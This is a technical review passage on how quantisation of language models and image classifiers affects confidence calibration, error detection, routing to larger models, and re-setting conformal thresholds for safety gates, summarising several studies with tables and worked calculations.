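Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found much greater damage in smaller models. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each shown with its options in eight orders. They simulated the simplest kind of rounding, in which each group of 64 weights shares one scale. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

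| Model and weights | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 16-bit | 0.68 | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 billion, 6-bit | 0.68 | 51.2% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 billion, 4-bit | 0.68 | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| 1.7 billion, 16-bit | 0.91 | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| 1.7 billion, 6-bit | 0.93 | 68.3% | 0.242 | 0.78 |
| 1.7 billion, 4-bit | 0.90 | 61.8% | 0.284 | 0.75 |

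Six-bit rounding did no measurable harm. Four-bit rounding cut the smaller model's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left its average confidence at 0.68, so a device that logged only confidence would show no change. The model's AUROC also fell to 0.56, which is close to chance.

Much of the damage was a bias toward one answer position. At four bits, the smaller model chose A 78% of the time, regardless of which option was there. Its accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on the position of the right answer. A test set with most of its right answers at A would therefore make this model look excellent.

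Rounding also affected questions that the original model had answered confidently. When the smaller 16-bit model had a wide gap between its top two options, reordering the options almost never changed its answer. After rounding to four bits, its answers to the same questions differed in 51% of pairs of orders, compared with 17% for the larger model. Rounding therefore no longer affects mainly doubtful cases once the damage is severe.

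The figure of 0.332 is possible at four bits but not typical. Better quantisers lose less, and errors of the same size can have different effects. When Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding errors in the smaller model with random noise of equal strength, its ECE was 0.224.

### Averaging over reordered options

A device can cancel much of the model's bias toward one answer position by asking the question four times, shifting the options one place each time so that each option appears once in every position. The device then averages the four probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

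One of Khan and colleagues' example questions is what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The smaller 4-bit model chose whichever answer was listed as A in all four orders, so it picked the right answer, flashlights and batteries, only once. After averaging over the orders, that answer had a probability of 0.38 and the runner-up had 0.24.

Averaging raised this model's accuracy on all the questions from 35.1% to 47.8% and its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66, and cut its ECE from 0.332 to 0.087. Temperature scaling could also have reduced the ECE with only one pass, but it would not have corrected any answers. For the larger 4-bit model, averaging cut the ECE from 0.284 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.78.

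The two models now had almost the same ECE but were miscalibrated in opposite directions. The smaller one was underconfident, with an average confidence of 39% and an accuracy of 48%. The larger one was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 67%. A gate that used these confidences without correction would reject too many right answers from the smaller model and accept too many wrong ones from the larger.

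Averaging cannot restore accuracy lost to rounding. At three bits, the smaller model had an ECE of only 0.054 after averaging, but it was right 26% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

The main drawback is that the model must run four times instead of once. Khan and colleagues measured how much weight data the processor reads, relative to one 16-bit pass. One 4-bit pass requires 0.27 times as much data, and four require 1.06 times as much. Two 6-bit passes require 0.78 times as much, and the smaller model was more accurate with them (53.6%) than with four 4-bit passes (47.8%).

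Six-bit weights are also the better choice for a gate if they fit, although they need almost 50% more memory. A single 6-bit pass had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the four 4-bit passes, and read little more than a third as much weight data. Its ECE was higher, at 0.167, but engineers could try to correct that with temperature scaling. A device that can process all four orders together reads the weights only once, which makes averaging much less demanding. Khan and colleagues did not measure time or energy.

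### Mouth lesions at four bits

In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral-7B on descriptions of patients with mouth lesions. The model had to choose between oral cancer, a mucocele (a harmless mucus-filled cyst) and atrophic glossitis (a smooth, inflamed tongue). The researchers compared confidence from token probabilities with a method based on embedding distances.

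| Score | ECE, 16-bit | ECE, 4-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.981 | 0.935 |
| Embedding distance | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The test used one model and 300 synthetic descriptions, 100 for each condition. An oral pathologist had checked that each description contained the features needed for the diagnosis, so real clinical notes would probably be harder.

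Sharma and colleagues do not define the AUROC in this comparison, but it probably measures how well the probabilities separate the three conditions, not how well they detect errors. When the researchers did measure error detection, on 669 published case reports, token probabilities averaged an AUROC of only 0.760 across six models. The drop from 0.981 to 0.935 is therefore weak evidence about how well a gate would catch errors. The rise in ECE is more informative because it shows that confidence matched accuracy less well.

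In the embedding method, the language model invents patient descriptions for each possible diagnosis. The method uses a separate embedding model to compare these with the real description. It gives more probability to diagnoses whose invented descriptions are close to the real one, and tightens the distance limit over several rounds. It does not use token probabilities, so rounding errors in them do not affect it directly.

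However, the method compared the descriptions using a large embedding model hosted by OpenAI, so this step did not run at four bits. With a small local embedding model and 16-bit Mistral, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 81.3%. The method also took 15 to 25 seconds per patient on data-centre hardware. Its apparent improvement at four bits could be ordinary variation, since changing the randomness of the generated text cut its ECE from 0.036 to 0.01 without quantisation.

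The method's 12 remaining errors are a more serious problem. All were cancers classified as mucoceles, and they made up 12% of the cancers in the test. The method assigned these wrong diagnoses an average probability of 0.889, and in five cases the probability was close to 1. A gate that used this score would have accepted those five at any practical threshold.

Agreement between repeated answers was a poor way to detect the model's errors on the published case reports, with an average AUROC of 0.584. The answers were right 77% of the time. When the model was wrong, it often repeated the same mistake, so agreement between its answers was high.

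### Choosing examples that preserve doubt

Engineers can try to protect the confidence scores during quantisation. GPTQ, a common method, rounds a model's weights one layer at a time and uses a sample of text to estimate which errors matter most. The sample often comes from Wikipedia or other web pages, which may contain few cases where the model gives two answers nearly equal probability. Small rounding errors can change the model's answer in those cases.

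Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, propose Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), which adds such cases to the sample:

1. Run the original model on 1,024 candidate questions.
2. Calculate the doubt for each question as 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely answers.
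3. Fill a chosen share of the 128 places in the sample with the most doubtful questions, and the rest with ordinary text and random questions.
4. Run GPTQ as usual.

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The extra work happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the device.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They mainly measured the quantised models' agreement with the originals, whether or not the originals were right. On SQuAD2, the models had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question, which is similar to deciding whether to abstain. The quantised models agreed with the originals on 85.0% of decisions when 75% of the sample was doubtful questions, and on 74.5% when the sample came from Wikipedia.

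One model, Llama-3.2-1B, pulls down DPQ's average agreement. Without it, the average was 93.6%, so that model must have agreed with its original only about 24% of the time, far less than a coin toss would. The leading rival methods did no better on this model. On the other seven models, DPQ was only slightly ahead of the 92.9% reached by a method that picks varied examples without considering uncertainty.

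The ranking was different on six benchmarks where every question has an answer. The 75% recipe reached 81.8% agreement, a sample with 50% doubtful questions reached 83.2%, and NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no sample, reached 86.4%.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of inputs. Suppose doubtful cases make up a share *θ* of the inputs in use and a share *r* of the sample. If the doubtful and ordinary cases do not overlap, the distance between the two mixtures is |*θ* − *r*|. For any loss between 0 and 1, the average loss in use can differ from the average loss on the sample's mixture by at most this distance. A sample with 75% doubtful questions matches an application where *θ* is 0.75, but the distance is 0.55 if *θ* is 0.20.

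This is only an upper limit, and the SQuAD2 results do not follow it smoothly. Agreement stayed between 81.0% and 81.4% when 0%, 25% or 50% of the questions were doubtful, rose to 85.0% at 75%, and fell to 80.8% at 100%. The share of doubtful questions that worked best in these tests may therefore not be the best for a different model or application.

*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) supports the point that the calibration sample should resemble the intended use. At two bits, one method recovered accuracy mainly on the kinds of task in its sample. About 90% of the gain remained even when wrong answers in the sample were marked as correct, so the kind of text seems to matter much more than the answers.

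### When the original's doubt was wrong

A quantised model that copies its original perfectly also copies its miscalibration. If the original is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, the copy will be too. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the six answerable benchmarks, the original models averaged 0.71 confidence in their wrong answers and 0.84 in their right ones.

A quantised model can agree more closely with the original and still be worse calibrated. When Yang and colleagues tested AWQ, a different quantiser, on SQuAD2, using their 75% recipe instead of Wikipedia text raised agreement from 84.8% to 85.5% but also raised the ECE from 0.21 to 0.25. Rounding can make an overconfident model better calibrated by accident, and a method that preserves the original model's scores may prevent that improvement.

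Preserving the original model's uncertainty is still useful if engineers have already tested a confidence threshold on that model, because the threshold is more likely to work on the quantised version. They can also correct the confidence scale afterwards with temperature scaling. On the answerable benchmarks, fitting one temperature for each model and dataset moved the expected calibration error (ECE) of the DPQ models from 0.004 above the originals' to 0.056 below it. The originals were not corrected, so this does not show that the quantised models were better. Temperature scaling cannot undo a reversed decision, which is a good reason to preserve the decisions before correcting the scale.

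Comparing the two versions' answers and resetting the threshold are still necessary after either step. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the researchers kept the error rate below a 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits by recalibrating at each precision.

### One threshold for every subject

A phone assistant may answer questions about many subjects with the same gate. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether confidence is equally informative in each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 3,000 trivia questions in its own words, with 16-bit and 5-bit weights. Cacioli used the average log-probability per token as the confidence score and calculated its AUROC for detecting errors:

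| Subject | Questions | 5-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 847 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 956 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science and technology | 616 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The subjects are in the same order at both precisions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for Cacioli's conclusion that the ranking is stable. With this many questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences between subjects at 16 bits could be chance. The gap between arts and science at five bits is less likely to be chance.

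The difference between an AUROC of 0.71 and one of 0.62 affects how many accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time in both subjects, and the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the gate accepts the more confident half of the answers in each subject, about 17% of the accepted answers are wrong at the higher AUROC and about 23% at the lower. Both rates would be far too high for most safety uses.

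A shared threshold could accept a different share of answers in each subject, which might widen or narrow this gap. Engineers therefore need to measure coverage and risk separately for each subject. They should also be careful with measures that adjust for difficulty. By one such measure, the M-ratio, arts had the least informative confidence of the four subjects at five bits and the most informative at 16. Cacioli attributes the change mainly to the adjustment, which shifted by different amounts in different subjects.

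### Free text and agents

Most of these results come from questions with a fixed list of answers. When a model writes freely, there are no options to reorder, and the embedding method has no list of diagnoses to compare. Cacioli's test used written answers, but they were short and easy to mark. A long answer can contain ten correct statements and one dangerous one, and an average over all its tokens could hide the error.

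*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of detecting made-up answers in free text at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using 116 test scenarios. Its own method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, won most often at every precision. However, win rates only rank the methods against each other, so all of them could have become worse at four bits.

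*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that a vendor already ships on devices and found that low-compute confidence signals from a single answer did not work well for that model. *Routing Without Training* (2026) instead uses agreement between answers to varied prompts to decide when a local model should send a question to the cloud. The method stops prompting the model once it has enough evidence, which reduces the number of model runs, but it can still miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

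The effects of quantisation can be even harder to see in agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared a 16-bit agent with its 4-bit version in 456 simulated customer-service conversations. The final score stayed about the same, but the share of tool calls that named a non-existent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. An agent can often recover from such a mistake by trying again, so the task may still succeed.

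Results on how quantization affects recovery from tool failures are inconsistent. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), which used twenty tasks, the 4-bit version of a Qwen model recovered 50 percentage points more often than the 8-bit version with one prompt and 35 points less often with another.

Software can catch a call to a non-existent tool without an uncertainty estimate, by checking the name against a list. A call to a real tool with the wrong dose or recipient is much harder to catch, and the agent may be unable to reverse it. A safety gate would have to check each such action before the device carries it out. The error rate per action would also have to be very low, because an agent that gets 99% of its actions right has only an 82% chance of completing 20 without a mistake, assuming errors are independent.

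## Comparing a compressed model with its original

Engineers who compress a model usually keep the original, so they can run both versions on the same unlabeled inputs and see where the outputs differ. If the two disagree about an input, the device's answer may be wrong, so a gate could use the disagreement as an uncertainty estimate. Two studies from late 2026 tested this idea, one on mammograms and the other on multiple-choice questions, and their results seem to conflict.

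### Changed answers behind a stable accuracy

*Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks with versions converted by TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, common tools for Android and Apple phones. One 8-bit digit classifier gave a different answer from its original on 14 of 10,000 clean images. With artificial fog added to the images, it gave a different answer on 542, although its accuracy changed by only 0.78 percentage points.

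In 82% of 294 comparisons, the compressed model disagreed with its original more often on shifted data than on ordinary test data. However, 33 of the 53 exceptions came from the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions of two CIFAR-10 networks, which disagreed more often on clean photographs than on most kinds of corrupted ones. A rise in disagreement is therefore not a reliable sign that the inputs have changed.

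Another of the networks, a wildlife classifier, labelled 216 photographs differently after conversion, but its accuracy did not change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such changes in language models "flips". They found that about as many right answers turned wrong as wrong answers turned right. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) also report changes in behaviour while accuracy and perplexity stayed stable.

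*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but exactly one of the two versions was right on a median of 12% of questions. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

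The same happens with image classifiers at eight bits. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted a ResNet-50 to INT8 with ONNX Runtime, a widely used conversion tool, and tested it on 7,854 photographs. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but the predicted label changed for about 320 photographs. Of these predictions, 114 went from right to wrong, 102 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong label to another. Two INT8 versions calibrated on different sets of 256 images disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the photographs, so engineers who rebuild a model need to repeat the comparison.

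### Mammograms at eight bits

Kotla and Gomez trained four classifiers to label breast abnormalities as benign or malignant, then converted them to INT8 without further training. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions' output probabilities, which is 1 when the probabilities match. They counted a similarity below 0.8 as strong disagreement. Each classifier was trained three times and tested on 384 images each time, for a total of 1,152 predictions.

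ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.5% after conversion to INT8. The INT8 version was right on 30.1% of the 123 predictions where it strongly disagreed with the original, compared with 70.8% of the others. Most of this difference follows from having only two classes, so disagreement is less useful for finding errors than it appears.

Suppose both versions choose the same label. Their similarity can fall below 0.8 only if one version is more than 87.5% confident and the other less than about 57%. In most cases of strong disagreement, the labels therefore differ, and with two classes exactly one of them must be right. The two accuracies should then add up to about 100%, as they do here (these are averages over the three training runs):

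| Classifier | Strong disagreements | FP32 accuracy on them | INT8 accuracy on them | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 70.1% | 30.7% | 100.8% |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 76.8% | 22.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 52.4% | 44.6% | 97.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 74.5% | 25.5% | 100.0% |

The INT8 accuracy is low mostly because the original ResNet-50 was right on about 70% of these images, and the INT8 model is wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct original. The original's overall accuracy is 73.0%, so these images were not much harder for it than usual, but rounding changed its answer. Wide ResNet-50 was the only model whose disagreements were on images that were clearly harder for its original too.

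The signal also misses most errors. The INT8 ResNet-50 made about 386 mistakes, and only about 86 of them came with strong disagreement between the two versions. Even when the versions' outputs had a similarity of at least 0.95, about 26% of the INT8 answers were wrong. These are mostly errors that both versions make, so comparing the versions cannot reveal them. Better quantisation would weaken the signal further, because an INT8 version that copied the original perfectly would never disagree with it but would still get 27% of its answers wrong.

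Kotla and Gomez found that disagreement between the original and the INT8 version separated right from wrong answers better than the INT8 version's own confidence did. If a gate rejected the quarter of images with the lowest similarity, about 26% of the accepted ResNet-50 answers would be wrong, compared with 29% if it rejected the same number by confidence. But to calculate the similarity, the device has to run both models on every image. The original alone gets 27% wrong without rejecting anything, so a device that can run it has little reason to rely on the INT8 answers.

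### Two precisions of one language model

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tried a comparison that a small device could run more easily. An 8-bit version of a language model answers a multiple-choice question, and a copy with fewer bits then reads the same question. If the 8-bit version chooses answer *y*, the score is

*u* = 1 − *p*_low(*y*)

where *p*_low(*y*) is the probability that the lower-precision copy gives to that answer. For instance, if the 8-bit version chooses B and the copy gives B a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.70.

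The study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 8,398 questions from four benchmarks. It used half the questions to choose the best copy and score, and the other half to measure how well the scores detected wrong answers. The second column gives the extra weight data that the processor must read, relative to one 8-bit pass.

| Score | Extra data read | AUROC, 0.6 billion | AUROC, 1.7 billion |
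|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt from the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence scores and 6-bit copy combined | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| 8-bit version with shifted options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The 6-bit copy did no better than entropy, which the device gets from the first answer without running anything else. This is partly because the score barely measures disagreement when the copy is good. If the copy were identical to the 8-bit version, *u* would be one minus the ordinary confidence, which already has an AUROC of 0.680 on the smaller model. Checking whether the two versions chose different answers gave a much weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.553 over all the questions.

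Compressing a model to fewer bits makes it disagree with the original more often, but doesn't make that disagreement a better estimate of uncertainty. The smaller model's 4-bit copy gave a different answer from the original 51% of the time, and its score had an AUROC of 0.550. At three bits, the copy answered almost at random and the AUROC was 0.472, slightly worse than chance.

Khan and T also replaced the 4-bit rounding errors with random noise of the same average strength. Three noisy copies had AUROCs from 0.531 to 0.649, so noise worked about as well as rounding. Two copies with noise matched separately to each group of weights did somewhat worse, at 0.468 and 0.553. This control covers only the smaller model at four bits, where the signal was already weak. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger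 study of 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models. Random noise disturbed the choice between the top two tokens much as real compression did.

Shifting the answer options by one place was more useful, probably because it exposes a model's bias toward one answer position. In one example, the smaller model gave a wrong answer with 97% confidence to a question about a characteristic of developed countries. The 6-bit copy gave the same wrong answer a probability of 96%, but the 8-bit version gave it only 29% after the options were shifted.

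Even the better score leaves many errors. If a gate accepted the most certain half of each model's answers, 38% of the smaller model's accepted answers would be wrong with entropy as the score, and 34% with shifted options. For the larger model, about 14% and 12% would be wrong.

The mammography and language results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. In the mammography study, the device ran a version that had lost 6.5 points of accuracy, and a better model was used to check its answers. In the language study, the answers came from an 8-bit version that was almost as accurate as the 16-bit original (for the smaller model, 49.5% against 49.6%), and a rougher copy was used to check them. Quantisation had caused few additional errors to detect, and the copy had learned nothing that the 8-bit version had not.

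A different model can catch more errors because it may not make the same mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one language model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The score did worse than entropy when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.86. The second model also needs its own memory, and in many of the tests it was larger or more accurate than the first.

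### Sending questions to a larger model

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight kinds of score for deciding when to send a question from a small language model to a larger one, using eight small models and 14 datasets. Routing worked best with scores that were good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence that the model stated in words did badly, while perplexity and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations were consistently among the best.

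Khan and T tested routing questions from their smaller model to the larger one, which reads 3.2 times as much weight data per question. The smaller model alone was right 49.5% of the time, and the larger one was right 67.5% of the time.

| How the system chooses questions | Accuracy, 20% sent | Accuracy, 50% sent |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.0% | 58.4% |
| Entropy | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Doubt from the 6-bit copy | 54.7% | 61.5% |
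| Shifted options | 56.7% | 63.3% |

Shifted options give the best accuracy for a given share of questions sent to the larger model, but they require an extra small-model pass for every question. With 20% sent, the extra data read is 1.00 + 0.20 × 3.2 = 1.64 times that of one small-model pass. With the same amount of extra data read, a system using entropy could send 51% of the questions and reach 61.3% accuracy. Even choosing half of the questions at random would give 58.4%, which is better than shifted options with 20% sent.

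This comparison adds up the work of both models, which makes sense if they run on the same device. If the larger model runs on a server with limited capacity, the share of questions sent to it may matter more, and an extra pass on the phone could be worthwhile. Once the system sends more than about 69% of the questions to the larger model, routing requires more data than using the larger model for everything.

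An agent can decide for each action whether to send it to a larger model. The agent in *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) based this decision on token probabilities and checks of the proposed tool call and its possible consequences. It completed 69 of 100 simulated office tasks with 30% of actions sent to the larger model, compared with 48 for the small model alone and 82 for the larger model alone. Sending the same share of actions at random completed 60 tasks on average. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.6 to 18.8 percentage points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

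### A check before release

Comparing the two versions is more useful before release, when engineers can run the original on a workstation and want to know what compression has changed. The comparison misses errors that both versions share, but this is acceptable here if engineers test the original for errors separately.

Rane proposes a small set of test inputs chosen to be sensitive to rounding. Engineers run the original model on a pool of images and keep the 200 for which its two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. They then count how many of these images get a different predicted class after conversion. This requires no labelled data, and the same set can be used to test every new build.

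In Rane's tests, the sensitive set detected all 40 converted image classifiers that had changed at least 0.5% of labels on the full test set. A random set of 200 images missed two of them. One INT8 ResNet-50 changed 51 labels in the sensitive set and 10 in the random one. But rejecting a model for a single changed label would rule out all 14 standard INT8 image classifiers in the study, including the four that had kept their accuracy. The number of changed labels is more useful, since ranking the converted models by it gave almost the same order as the full test. Rane ran the phone software on PC processors, so engineers would still need to repeat the test on the phone itself.

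For a language model, engineers can also compare the probabilities of the next token. The total variation between the original's probabilities *p* and the compressed model's probabilities *q* is

TV = ½ Σᵥ |*p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ|

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Felicio found that the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. An average of 0.04 would therefore mean that about 4% of the choices had changed. The ratio was less dependable for computer code, where it fell below one for two models. It also applies only when both models read the same preceding text. When a model writes freely, one changed token can alter everything that follows.

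If engineers have labelled data, they can test whether the difference in accuracy is small enough. Singh gives the number of questions needed as

*n* ≈ 6.18 *d* / *m*²

where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, and *m* is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. With *d* = 0.12 and a limit of two percentage points, the test needs 1,855 questions. A limit of one point needs four times as many. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and gives the test an 80% chance of confirming it, so a real difference within the limit would require more.

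Neither equal accuracy nor a low count of changed labels is enough to approve a gate. The sensitive test set contains only inputs on which the original was unsure, and a strict gate would reject most of them. Hu and colleagues also found 226 disagreements on CIFAR-10 in which the most likely class led the next by more than 0.95, all involving 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions. Engineers should therefore also compare the versions on inputs that the gate accepts, including foggy or noisy ones, and record changes in the gate's decisions as well as in the labels.

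## Setting the threshold again after compression

When compression changes a gate's decisions, engineers need a new threshold and some assurance about how it will perform. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing thresholds with a mathematical guarantee that holds however poor the model's confidence scores are. It requires labelled examples that the model did not train on and assumes new cases resemble them.

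### One threshold from 500 examples

Suppose a classifier may return several labels for each input, and the right one must be among them at least 95% of the time. Engineers take 500 labelled examples and score each as −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so high scores mark the examples the model handled badly. The engineers sort the scores and use the one at position

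*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *n* is the number of examples, *α* is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score. If that score is 2.30, the device returns every label with a probability of at least 0.10.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 500 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the combined list. The device misses the correct label only if the new score takes one of the top 25 positions, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. This guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 cases is equally likely. Examples from summer and a new case from winter are not exchangeable.

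The 5% miss rate is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. With 500 calibration examples, the true miss rate of a particular threshold is typically about one percentage point above or below 5%. The guarantee does not apply to any single input or to a subgroup. If a tenth of a camera's frames come from night driving, the device could miss the correct label in 3% of daytime frames and 23% of night frames and still average 5%.

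It also doesn't limit the error rate among the inputs a gate accepts. Suppose a gate accepts an input only when the device returns exactly one label, and this happens for 400 of 1,000 inputs. All 50 of the expected misses could be among those 400, and then 12.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. (The conformal literature calls the probability of including the correct label "coverage", which is different from a gate's coverage.)

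Risk control directly limits the error rate among accepted answers. Engineers try a series of thresholds, count the accepted examples and the errors among them at each, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They then choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If 300 examples pass and 15 are wrong, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% upper bound is about 7.6%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet guarantee was based on the same idea.

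### Why the old threshold loses its guarantee

The counting argument works only if the device calculates new scores the same way the engineers calculated the first 500. If they used a 32-bit model and the device runs a 4-bit version, the new score is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the 4-bit model gives correct labels slightly less probability, so that only 455 of its own 500 scores are at or below 2.30. The old threshold would then miss the correct label about 9% of the time, and the original guarantee does not limit how high this error rate could go.

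Engineers can reset the threshold by running the compressed model on the labelled calibration examples, sorting its own scores and taking the 476th again. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, stress that this works for any compressed model, provided that engineers fix everything about it, including the prompt and temperature, before they use the calibration examples. If they compare ten quantised versions on the same 500 examples and keep the best one, the guarantee no longer strictly holds. They need one set of examples for choosing the version and another for setting its threshold.

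Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, tested a system in which four computers score the four options of an exam question and send the scores, rounded to a few bits, to a hub that averages them. A threshold then selects a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. When they kept the full-precision threshold with a Qwen2.5 model, the share of sets containing the right answer did not change detectably at eight bits, but fell by 0.7 percentage points at four bits and 1.7 at three bits. When they refitted the threshold, the share was between 90.4% and 90.7% at every precision, including two bits.

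These losses are small, but Dubey and Huo rounded the scores, not the model's weights. They also added random offsets before rounding, so the errors average zero and partly cancel across the four computers. Rounding a model's weights introduces fixed errors, which can shift many scores in the same direction. Khan and colleagues' small 4-bit model, for instance, lost 14 points of accuracy with no change in its average confidence. Keeping the old threshold could do much more harm when the weights are rounded.

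Refitting the threshold restores the guarantee, but it can't recover the information lost in compression. Even at full precision, Dubey and Huo's sets contained an average of 3.34 of the four options, which is little help to anyone choosing an answer. A worse model needs even larger sets to reach the same target. When Shihab and colleagues removed half the weights of a text classifier by the simplest method, the average set grew from 1.43 to 2.31 labels, though the sets included the right label 90% of the time in both cases. An increase is plausible, but the sizes are odd because the pruned model's first choice was right 93.4% of the time, so returning that label alone would have met the target.

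### Three language models at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Damage from compression appears in a gate as lower coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, from July 2026, set a new threshold for each of three language models at each precision, with risk limited to 10%. The models answered science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. The figures are averages over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

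| Model | Bits | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Risk | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| | 8 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% | 8% |
| | 4 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| | 8 | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 11% |
| | 4 | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
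| | 8 | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
| | 4 | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

Average risk stayed below 10% throughout. At four bits, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than four points, but its coverage fell by four-fifths, to about one question in 17. An engineer who checked only accuracy and risk would have approved a gate that sends almost every question to the fallback.

The measured risk also exceeded the 10% limit in 8% to 15% of splits, although the method is meant to keep the risk within that limit in at least 95% of them. The study attributes this to the small calibration sets, which it says make the confidence bound loose. A loose bound would make the threshold stricter, though, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, which gives it many chances to pass by luck. Each test half also has only about 586 questions, so the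 measured risk can exceed 10% when the true risk does not. At four bits, Gemma answered an average of about 34 test questions, and four errors in 34 would exceed the limit.

These tests used one threshold for all questions, and none applied a threshold set on the 16-bit model to a quantised one. The closest test changed the prompt instead of the model. With its usual prompt, Qwen answered 86.9% of the questions with a risk of 7.3%. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and the same threshold, coverage fell to 67.4% and risk rose to 20.3%. Someone monitoring only coverage would have missed the rise in risk and concluded that the gate had become more cautious. Refitting the threshold lowered risk to 6.7% but reduced coverage to 36.0%.

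### TCUQ and thresholds without labels

Refitting takes several hundred labelled examples, which are hard to collect once a device is in use. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a microcontroller monitor that adjusts its threshold from the unlabelled stream of inputs. It keeps a short history of the network's outputs, 16 steps for images and 20 for audio, and compares the current output with those from one, two and four steps earlier. Four signals make up its temporal-consistency score:

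- how much the class probabilities have changed, with the most recent step counting most
- how much the network's internal features have changed
- how many of the three earlier predictions had a different label
- how low the current confidence is, and how close the second-best class is.

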